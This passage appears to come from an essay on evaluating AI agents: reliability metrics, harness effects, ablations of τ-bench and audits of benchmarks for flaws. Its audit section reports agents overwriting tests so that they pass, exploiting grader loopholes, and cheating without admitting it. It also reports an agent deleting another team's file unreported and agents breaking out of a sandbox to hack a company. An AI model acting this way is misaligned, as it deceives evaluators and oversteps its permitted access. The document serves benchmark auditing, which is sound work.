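Requiring repeated success also lowers the scores of much stronger models on much simpler work. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test involves no tools or conversation, so the results are not direct evidence about agents, but they do show how a stricter metric affects scores.

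The questions come in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. Models answered every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%.

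The metric is very sensitive to rare errors. If a model answers three of a family's four questions correctly on all six tries and misses the fourth once, its single-try accuracy for the family is 23/24, or 96%, but its family pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. The metric also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4 (63.0% against 92.4%).

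About half of the lost points came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the failure rates would probably be lower on ordinary easy questions.

### Harness, provider, reasoning and cost

Even a precise score applies only to the setup that produced it. The *TAU-bench Airline* page of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists pairs of models and scaffolds (another word for harnesses), each tested once on 50 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini appears twice at its high reasoning setting, with scores of 56% and 18%, a gap far too wide for chance alone to explain. At the low setting, it scores 36% and 22%. More reasoning can therefore appear to help greatly (from 22% to 56%) or to hurt (from 36% to 18%), depending on which scores are compared.

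Other comparisons also found large differences between harnesses:

- On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).
- On 15 τ-bench retail tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold and moved GPT-4o between 66.7% and 40.0%. This is a difference of four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise in a single trial at about two.
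- *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

These comparisons can exaggerate the harness's influence if they don't also measure how much scores change when the harness stays the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measured this by rerunning agents with nothing changed. On a set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a plain rerun. The paper found real effects on pass rates for particular pairings, but which harness was better depended on the model. It also cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a very low score may be the result of a poor connection.

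A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it, so OpenRouter tests the same services that its customers use. In its 3 December 2026 results for the airline test, GPT-5.1 was first with 80.0%, and the entry in thirtieth place had 75.8%. For most of the top entries with repeated runs, the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 3 points. This variation and the small number of tasks make the order of those 30 entries nearly meaningless. OpenRouter always uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulated customer, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from other sites.

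The differences in cost are much clearer. GPT-5.1 cost $0.39 per task, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 77.9% at $0.015 per task, about 1/26 as much. On Princeton's page, o4-mini scored 56% at a cost of $11.36 for the whole test, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% at $180.49. A buyer could reasonably choose between such models on price, since the test results don't show which is more accurate.

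The effect of a larger reasoning budget depends on the model and the task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its family pass^4 from 35.3% to 67.6%, whereas Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings. Extra reasoning generally helped much more with text and symbols than with images.

### Consistently wrong

An agent can also be consistent without being any good. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task five times and calculate

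outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that an agent always passes or always fails counts as 1, and one that it passes four times out of five counts as 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues' results page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the 26 airline tasks left after faulty ones were removed. One agent has an accuracy of 78.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.50, while another has an accuracy of only 32.1% but a consistency of 0.69, because it fails many of the same tasks every time. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that overall reliability, which also includes robustness and predictability, improved much more slowly than accuracy. They tested each benchmark with only one harness, so other setups might show a different pattern.

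Consistent failure is especially hard to notice when the agent appears to have finished the job. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four coding agents five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its fixes were wrong, which Mehta calls a silent semantic failure. On those 19 tasks, GPT-5's outcome consistency is 1 and its pass^5 is 0.

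The wrong fixes for a task also resembled one another, which suggests that the agent often misread the problem the same way each time. But Mehta compared them with fixes for unrelated tasks, and two fixes for the same bug will share some code even if they contain different mistakes. If an agent does repeat one misreading, running it five times and choosing the most common answer won't help.

Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised GPT-5's success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Mehta then gave the agents bugs that someone had already fixed, where the right response was to leave the code alone. Each of the four agents changed the code anyway in at least 60% of runs.

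## Finding out what a score says about reasoning

Jordan Chen, a customer in τ-Banking, asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank's rules make this order impossible. A customer with a closed account can't open business checking. Closing the personal checking account would also leave Jordan with only a 12-day-old account, and opening savings requires an account that is at least 14 days old. Shi and colleagues explain that the agent has to open both new accounts before it closes anything.

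An agent could fail this task for unrelated reasons. A voice agent might mishear the name and look up the wrong customer. A text agent might never find the rule about closed accounts, or might read both rules and start with the first request anyway. The state check scores all of these failures zero. An agent could also pass without noticing either rule if it happens to open new accounts before closing old ones. Using the same order, it would fail a task in which the closures had to come first.

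A tester can separate these cases by removing one difficulty and rerunning the test, by reading the trajectories, or by grading the steps as well as the final result.

### Taking away the customer

Barres and colleagues removed difficulties from τ²-bench's telecom tasks by running them in three modes:

- In the default mode, the agent guides the simulated customer through the repair.
- In the no-user mode, the agent gets a written ticket describing the problem and operates the phone itself.
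- In the oracle-plan mode, the customer is back, but the agent gets the correct sequence of tool calls in advance.

If an agent scores much higher without the customer, that suggests it loses points when it has to guide someone, and a much higher score when it is given the plan suggests it has trouble working out what to do.

In the default mode, where GPT-4.1 played the customer, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of attempts and o4-mini passed 42%. Without the customer, their scores rose by 18 and 25 points, to about 52% and 67%. Chance alone would rarely produce gains this large on 114 tasks, since the interval around each gain is at most about ±13 points. The 7-point difference between the gains is well within the noise, so it doesn't show that o4-mini was worse at guiding people. The plan also helped both models, especially o4-mini.

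The gap of roughly 20 points reflects more than communication. The ticket in the no-user mode includes the success criteria, which a real customer wouldn't supply, and removing the customer also removes the simulator's mistakes. A cleaner comparison would give the agent the same ticket in both modes and change only who operates the phone.

The gap was 30 to 40 points on short tasks and under 20 on long ones. Both models did badly on long tasks even when they controlled everything, so removing the customer could raise their scores less. The smaller gap doesn't mean that guiding a customer gets easier as the repair gets longer.

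Barres and colleagues also gave the agents a more detailed troubleshooting guide. It slightly raised scores in the default and no-user modes but lowered them in the oracle-plan mode, perhaps because the agents then had to reconcile two sets of instructions.

Agents also tended to do better with an office administrator who was comfortable with phones than with an anxious retired librarian. But each task had only one randomly assigned persona, so the difference may partly come from the tasks. Running every task with both personas would separate the effect of the customer from the effect of the task.

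These results are for models from early 2025. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, so removing the customer could raise its score by at most 0.7 points. This shows that the model can guide a simulated customer through these repairs. Testing whether leading models still do worse when they have to guide a customer would require harder tasks. For the older models, Stanford AIMS Lab has released task-by-task results from the original telecom experiments, so anyone can check which tasks the agents passed only without a customer.

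### Supplying the right documents

Search is the obvious difficulty to remove from τ-Banking. Shi and colleagues gave each agent exactly the documents it needed for the task and compared the resulting score with the agent's best score when it had to search.

| Model | Best score with search | Documents supplied | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12.4% | 15.7% | 3 |
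| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 16 |

The best scores in the two columns, about 25% and 40%, belong to different models, and no single model gained more than 18 points.

As a crude model, suppose that an agent passes only if it finds the documents and uses them correctly, and that these two steps are independent. Opus's chance of using the documents correctly is then 39.7%, and its chance of finding them is 24.7 ÷ 39.7, or about 62%. Perfect search would raise its score to 40%, while perfect use of the documents it found would raise it to 62%. The same calculation gives GPT-5.2 with high reasoning a 78% chance of finding the documents and a 33% chance of using them correctly. In this model, using the documents is the bigger obstacle for all six entries in the table.

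"Using the documents" involves much besides reasoning, though, such as talking to the customer. The two GPT-5.2 rows are better evidence about reasoning. Given the same documents, the model scored 32.7% at its high reasoning setting and 15.7% with reasoning turned off.

Supplying the relevant documents also removes the irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues put the whole collection into the prompt, so the agent didn't have to search, and the best score was only about 12%. GPT-5.2 did twice as well when it searched. An agent must therefore pick out what is relevant as well as get access to it, and even a very good search tool might not raise its score to those in the third column.

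Search depends on reasoning, because the agent has to decide what to look for. Shi and colleagues measured document recall, the share of the needed documents that appeared in the agent's context at any point. With the same search tool, Opus had a recall of 57%, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning had 28%. Low recall could therefore result from a poor search tool or from poor queries by the agent.

Other testers can make similar comparisons with newer models. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a version of the banking test that lets testers choose how the agent accesses the documents. The default is a plain text search. Since the search method can change a model's score by several points, testers who publish a banking score should state which method the agent used.

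### Reading the trajectories

Removing a difficulty shows how much it matters overall, but not what an agent did wrong in a particular episode. Shi and colleagues had a language model explain each failed attempt from its trajectory and the task's specification, then grouped the explanations. These were the four most common and informative groups:

- In about 23% of failures, the agent searched inefficiently or made an unjustified assumption. When a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed that she meant a credit card.
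- In about 14.5%, it misjudged how products interact. Some agents recommended a savings account with a promotional boost when another account paid more without one.
- In about 5%, it did things in the wrong order, which is the trap in Jordan's task.
- In about 4%, it believed a customer's claim without checking. One customer says that the bank has approved all his disputes, and many agents credited his account although a dispute was still under review.

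Together these make up less than half of the failures. The explanations came from a language model, which can explain a failure plausibly without identifying its cause, so they are most useful for suggesting the next experiment. For example, if agents often assume that "account" means a credit card, a tester can name the type of account in the request and see whether the failures disappear.

By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had taken the lead. In a post about the newer results, Shi and colleagues describe three habits that distinguished the strongest agents across thousands of trajectories.

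The strongest agents kept searching as the conversation changed. When a customer grew more frustrated, GPT-5.5 looked up the procedure for escalating the case, while weaker models continued with their original plan. The strongest agents also searched more precisely. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and still scored 12 points higher. They also stopped when they had done what the customer wanted. Weaker agents often completed the right actions and then added an unrequested one, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Opus 4.6.

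The unrequested extras show how different failures can produce the same score. An agent that files an extra dispute and one that never finds the replacement procedure both fail the state check and score zero, but the first needs more restraint and the second needs better search. A developer who saw only the scores might spend weeks improving search for an agent that already searches well.

The findings don't establish that these habits caused the higher scores. GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.2 in many ways, and it may search less because it understands the task better. The search tools also changed. Each agent in the launch results had one main way to search, while the later agents could choose among keyword search, search by meaning and a command line. A simple test would be to limit GPT-5.2 to nine searches per task, which would probably lower its score.

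### Banking scores since launch

| Results from | Tested by | Top model | Score | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| May 2026 | Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The best reliability rose by about half between March and May, although it more than doubles in this table. The table's 9.3% comes from the setup with the best single-attempt score. With a different search tool, GPT-5.2 reached a pass^4 of 13.4% at launch.

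The December figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, where Grok 4.6 follows with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The top three scores differ by less than one task out of 97. The firm says it replaced the telecom test with banking in its overall index in June to separate the leading models better (Artificial Analysis, 2026), then removed banking in September. That removal may be why no GPT-6 model is among the top three.

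The rise from 37.4% to 51.3% reflects both progress and changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis adopted version 1.0.1, which updated the tasks and corrected the grading of episodes in which an agent recovers after something goes wrong, so some earlier failures may have been grading errors. The firm reported that most models moved by less than a point on its index, but banking counted for only about 5% of the index, so even a 10-point change in a model's banking score would have moved it by about half a point.

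### Grading the path

Reading thousands of trajectories is slow, and two readers may disagree about which steps were useful. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents TAE-Bench, a benchmark that automates part of this work. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code, with no simulated customer. All 27 models tested ran in the same harness with the same 27 tools, so differences in their trajectories should come mostly from the models.

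Each task has an evidence graph. Its nodes are the facts, intermediate results and final states that a solution may need, and its edges record which of them support which. In one task, an agent audits expense claims, and the graph for claim C04 includes three connected nodes:

receipt C04 shows alcohol + policy has a rule on alcohol → mark C04 as ALCOHOL

A program checks whether each tool call produced the evidence for a node. The agent can get the receipt's contents by looking at the photograph or by running text recognition, and the program accepts either. Liu and colleagues had three experts solve every task independently and combined the evidence they had used, to avoid building the graphs around one person's method.

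The program then labels every call except the final submission. Here is how it might label an agent that handles C04 correctly but clumsily:

| Call | Label |
|---|---|
| Reads the policy | Effective |
| Tries to open the receipt with the wrong filename | Error |
| Reads the policy again | Repeat |
| Runs text recognition on the receipt | Effective |
| Enlarges the same receipt | Redundant |
| Writes "C04: ALCOHOL" in the audit file | Effective |

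The effective interaction rate (EIR) is the number of effective calls divided by all calls, here 3/6, or 50%. An agent that made only the three effective calls would reach the same final answer with an EIR of 100%. Preparatory work can also count. For example, writing a script is effective if the agent runs it and the output provides new evidence. A model's overall EIR is the average over the tasks it solved.

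Liu and colleagues divide the tasks into 148 routine ones, which follow stated rules, and 43 strategy tasks, in which the agent has to infer something unstated or choose between explanations. All 27 models had lower accuracy and lower EIR on the strategy tasks. These are four of the strongest:

| Model | Routine: solved | EIR | Calls per task | Strategy: solved | EIR | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
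| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2% | 72.1% | 18.6 | 60.5% | 50.2% | 24.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 |

Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved equally many strategy tasks, but Kimi made more than twice as many calls. Sol had a high EIR on strategy tasks, but it may have been graded on easier ones, because EIR covers only solved tasks and Sol solved fewer. Comparing two models on tasks that both solved avoids this problem. On 158 such tasks, Astra averaged 15.2 calls and Terra 18.9, and Astra's EIR was 8 points higher.

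A high EIR doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. If an agent looked at the C04 receipt, guessed that the company doesn't reimburse alcohol and wrote down the right label, both of its calls would count as effective and its EIR would be 100%. The program doesn't require the agent to find the supporting evidence first, because other routes to the same result may be valid. A tester worried about guessing can check which nodes the agent never reached.

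A low EIR can also accompany good reasoning. In one geometry task, the models had to work out the structure of a shape from an image. Kimi-K3 failed after 64 calls, 5 of them effective. Kimi-K3.1-Pro built each candidate, projected it back onto the image and measured the fit. The right one was off by about 2 pixels and the others by about 13. This was an excellent way to choose, but the program counted only 8 of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 35 calls as effective. Kimi-K3's trajectory is far more informative than either percentage, because it shows that the model submitted a candidate that conflicted with its own earlier observations.

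Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs can miss useful exploration, such as a second look at a blurred receipt. They propose having two reviewers label trajectories without seeing the program's labels, and would accept a program that misses up to 10% of the useful calls. Differences of two or three points in EIR therefore don't mean much.

### Whether the path matters when the ending is right

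A company buying an agent could reasonably object that only outcomes matter, since its customers never see the agent's searches. A grader that rewards particular steps may also penalise an agent for finding a better method than the test's author had in mind.

Even on this view, some aspects of how an agent completes a task matter because customers experience them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored similarly on banking tasks when searching by command line, but GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long per task.

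The stronger reply is that a test covers only a few situations, and the path helps to show whether success will transfer to others. For example, an agent that cancels a flight without checking the booking date gets the right result only if the customer has told the truth about it. TAE-Bench's published results allow a rough check of whether a path measure predicts success elsewhere. Across the 27 models, routine accuracy predicted accuracy on the harder strategy tasks better than routine EIR did, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.46. Routine EIR also adds little to the prediction once routine accuracy is known.

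This is evidence against using efficiency as a sign of transferable skill, but not against every kind of path evidence, because EIR doesn't measure whether an agent checked what it needed to. It also suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A tester could write a second version of Jordan's task in which the bank requires customers to close old accounts before opening new ones. An agent that opens accounts first out of habit would fail, and the state check would detect the failure without anyone reading the trajectory. With enough variants like this, testers could detect most lucky paths from outcomes alone. Path evidence is most useful when a benchmark has few tasks, or when nobody can change the facts and rerun the test.

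Changing the facts is also a useful way to check an agent's own explanations. Many trajectories include text that the model wrote before acting, but this text may be incomplete or give a reason that had little influence on the action. Tool results have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues warn that matching a piece of evidence doesn't prove that the agent understood or used it. If an agent writes that it is opening Jordan's new accounts first because of the rule about closed accounts, a tester can delete both ordering rules from the documents and run the task several more times. If the agent still always opens the new accounts first, the rule probably wasn't the reason.

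## Checking a benchmark for wrong answers, shortcuts and ceilings

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty messages, and it passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35%.

Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch problems like this. They based its checks for tasks, graders and reporting on 17 popular benchmarks. They then examined ten benchmarks and found flawed tasks or graders in most of them. The developers of eight hadn't acknowledged their benchmarks' design weaknesses.

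A builder can turn the checklist into an audit that starts with the cheapest checks, which are running an agent that does nothing and replaying a known solution. Both cost very little because neither needs a language model as the agent. The builder can then do the slower work of reading the tasks that every agent fails, putting the answers where agents can't access them, searching for leaked tasks, and estimating the highest score an agent could get by doing the tasks properly.

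### Running an agent that does nothing

In 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the gold state is the database as it was at the start. An agent that does nothing also matches that state. In retail, only 6% of the tasks, or about 7 of 115, are of this kind.

These tasks also make higher scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 56% on the airline test passes 28 tasks. If those include all 19 refusals, it completed only 9 of the 31 tasks that required a change. An agent that complies too readily and fails most of the refusals could get the same score by completing nearly all of the others. A builder should therefore report the two groups separately.

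Other trivial agents are worth trying. One that prints the whole database into its messages would pass a further 2% of the airline tasks, because the grader for those tasks only searches the messages for a string from the database. On the web benchmark WebArena, Zhu and colleagues found that the LLM judge marked an empty reply correct when the right answer was "N/A".

Deleting the refusal tasks would lower the do-nothing score, but it would also remove the test of whether an agent can refuse a request. A better solution is to require an action that a do-nothing agent won't take. In the telecom domain, the phone is broken at the start, so an agent that does nothing usually fails. For faults that can't be repaired, the grader also checks for an expected action, according to *Tau3 Bench*, an independent guide to the benchmark's code. An airline grader could similarly require the agent to look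 up the reservation before refusing.

### Replaying right and wrong solutions

The next check looks for tasks that nobody can pass. A script starts from a fresh copy of the environment, makes the tool calls in the task author's answer, and submits the result to the grader. If the result fails, the task or the grader is broken.

Builders need to repeat this check if a task depends on anything that can change. The desktop benchmark OSWorld included tasks on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, redesigns of those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. The broken tasks lowered a leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

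Submitting solutions known to be wrong is just as useful. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader originally looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Submitting a query with a SLEEP that never runs would have quickly exposed the flaw.

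However, replaying an answer can't show that it is right. In τ-bench, the gold state comes from the author's list of actions, so the replay passes even if those actions break the airline's rules. Someone has to compare every answer with the policy.

### The $150 certificate

A team at Amazon did this for the airline and retail domains. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, and lists the changes to each task. In airline Task 10, Ethan Martin's flight has been delayed, but he doesn't want to change or cancel his reservation. The policy allows a compensation certificate for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The benchmark's original answer nevertheless required the agent to send him a $150 certificate.

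The corrected answer contains only two lookups, one for Ethan's profile and one for his reservation. Assuming that the task doesn't also require some fact in the agent's messages, the grades change like this:

| What the agent does | Original grade | Corrected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the booking and refuses the certificate | Fail | Pass |
| Sends the $150 certificate | Pass | Fail |
| Returns an empty message | Fail | Pass |

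The correction rewards the right behaviour but also lets the do-nothing agent pass another task, because lookups don't change the database. Other corrections have the opposite effect. In Tasks 9, 11 and 13, the original answers contained no actions, and the corrected ones contain a cancellation, a flight change and a new booking. The do-nothing check is therefore worth repeating after every round of corrections.

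Some corrections allow more than one outcome. The original answer to Task 7 required the agent to book a flight with no checked bags, but a booking with three free bags would also comply with the policy, so the revised task accepts either. Other corrections probably don't affect any grades. In Task 8, Cuadron and colleagues removed two flight searches and a calculation from the answer, none of which changed the database.

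Estimates of how many airline tasks are faulty depend on what counts as a fault. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 instructions lacked necessary detail, but put the highest achievable score at about 70%, or 15 impossible tasks. A vague instruction doesn't make a task impossible. For example, a customer with two credit cards who is told to pay with "the credit card" will sometimes choose the one the grader accepts. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports 24 tasks with known issues.

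Princeton's researchers also excluded tasks whose answer keys have the wrong passenger details and tasks that refer to dates in the past, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The best accuracy listed is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 that remain. If one agent achieved both, it passed about a third of the 24 faulty tasks.

Sierra has since repaired many of them. Barres and colleagues list more than 75 task fixes for τ³-bench. These remove incorrect actions from the answers, clarify instructions, correct impossible constraints and specify what should happen when a customer's first choice isn't available. Sierra credits Amazon's audit and outside contributors, including Anthropic, for many of the changes. WebArena also has a repaired version, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, for which reviewers manually checked every task, reference answer and grader.

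### Reading the tasks that every agent fails

Checking every answer by hand is slow, so it makes sense to start with the tasks that even strong agents fail. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, which it had released in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks before OpenAI chose 500.

That wasn't enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

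- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. A fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't request. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
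- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages don't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately audited the ones most likely to be broken.

Terminal-Bench had similar problems. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, changed 28 of its tasks. The problems included outside software that had changed since the tasks were written, too little computing power, and instructions that didn't match the tests. After the repairs, every task had at least one successful attempt.

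A task that every agent fails may still be sound. The first agents tested failed almost all of the longest telecom tasks, but newer models pass nearly all of them. An auditor therefore has to read a task and some of its failed trajectories before deleting it.

Tasks that agents pass suspiciously often are also worth reading. One kind of attack in CVE-Bench requires the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Agents kept succeeding at it, and Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the server themselves. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10 points.

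### Keeping the answers out of reach

An agent that can run code may find the grader's files. In SWE-Lancer, which evaluates agents on paid programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected ZIP archive on the same machine as the agent. The agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could list the file names and overwrite the files. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

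It is safest to grade the work on a separate machine, or to load the tests only after the agent has stopped. Restricting network access is also important. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

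Agents take smaller shortcuts fairly often. Every model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of unprompted attempts for five models on cybersecurity tasks, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Cheating at these rates can change a score substantially. If an agent passes 70% of its runs but cheats in 12%, its success rate without cheating could be as low as 58%, or close to 70% if most of the cheating failed or the agent would have succeeded anyway. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning, so a tester has to inspect what the agent did.

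The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for a wider range of everyday work in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains. The headline figure is the average share of runs with cheating across the 25 scenarios. These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the two news reports:

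| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An agent that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would have a rate of 0.8%. The gap between the top two models is therefore too small to mean much, unlike the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

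Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than tampering with a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This is harmful, but a model's cheating rate doesn't show how much of its score on another benchmark is false, because that depends on which shortcuts the other benchmark offers.

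Detecting cheating is hard when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. Researchers can also use these tasks to test whether warning agents about some shortcuts discourages them from taking others. This method measures an agent's tendency to cheat, but it won't reveal accidental shortcuts already in a benchmark.

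### When a shortcut breaks no rule

An agent can also get a misleading score without cheating. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines an AutoLab task to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The task identifies a publicly documented best design with 60 comparisons. An agent submitted that design and got full marks, though its trajectory showed no sign that it had searched for a design itself.

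This is a fair success if the builder wants to know whether agents can produce a good network by any means, but the score is misleading as evidence that agents can discover algorithms. Shao and colleagues call this a problem of protocol validity, because the fault lies in what the test lets the agent see and do.

In their account, a shortcut distorts a score only if three things happen: the benchmark exposes useful information or control that the agent was supposed to do without, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score, and neither has one that copies hidden labels but gets no credit for them.

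They measure the distortion by comparing two scores on the same task:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score without it. If an agent gets 1.0 by submitting a published design and 0.3 when it has to find one itself, G is 0.7. Shao and colleagues found values of G from 0.45 to 1.00, but they could calculate it only where there was a fair score without the shortcut, so this range doesn't describe the average benchmark.

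The audit covered 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. It found exposures and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended) in two-thirds of the AutoLab tasks and 67.0% of the Frontier Science trajectories. These results call for caution because an LLM judge made the assessments, but the judge had to cite specific events and files, and the system checked that each citation existed.

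### Searching for leaked tasks

Hiding the answers from an agent during a test doesn't help if it has already seen them. The simplest leak is through the prompt. On 8 December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because some of the worked examples in the agent's prompt came from the test itself. A builder can catch this by searching the harness for customer names, order numbers and other distinctive strings from the tasks.

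Training data is harder to check because developers rarely publish it. SWE-bench's tasks come from public code repositories that also contain the original fixes. To test what models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one Django task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another fix from little more than the task's ID.

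GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so its questions could have revealed it. OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases, then reviewed the examples by hand.

A model may remember a fix but be able to pass without it. Better evidence that it needed the memory comes from tasks that are nearly impossible without inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

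In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested using SWE-bench Pro in the meantime. OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder signs of leakage on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Comparing the score with the ceiling

The audit also allows a rough estimate of the highest score a model could fairly get on SWE-bench Verified. The 59.4% comes to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If models could pass none of these and all the other tasks were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, less than 3 points below that.

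Such a ceiling applies only to agents that solve tasks in the intended way. GPT-5.2 could pass some of the nearly impossible tasks because of what it had seen in training. In τ-bench's airline domain, an agent that gives certificates to anyone who complains would pass the original version of Ethan's task. If a score exceeds the estimated ceiling, the tester should read the trajectories for the faulty tasks to see how the agent passed them.

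Errors can also change the order of models. Cuadron and colleagues tested three models before and after their corrections, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

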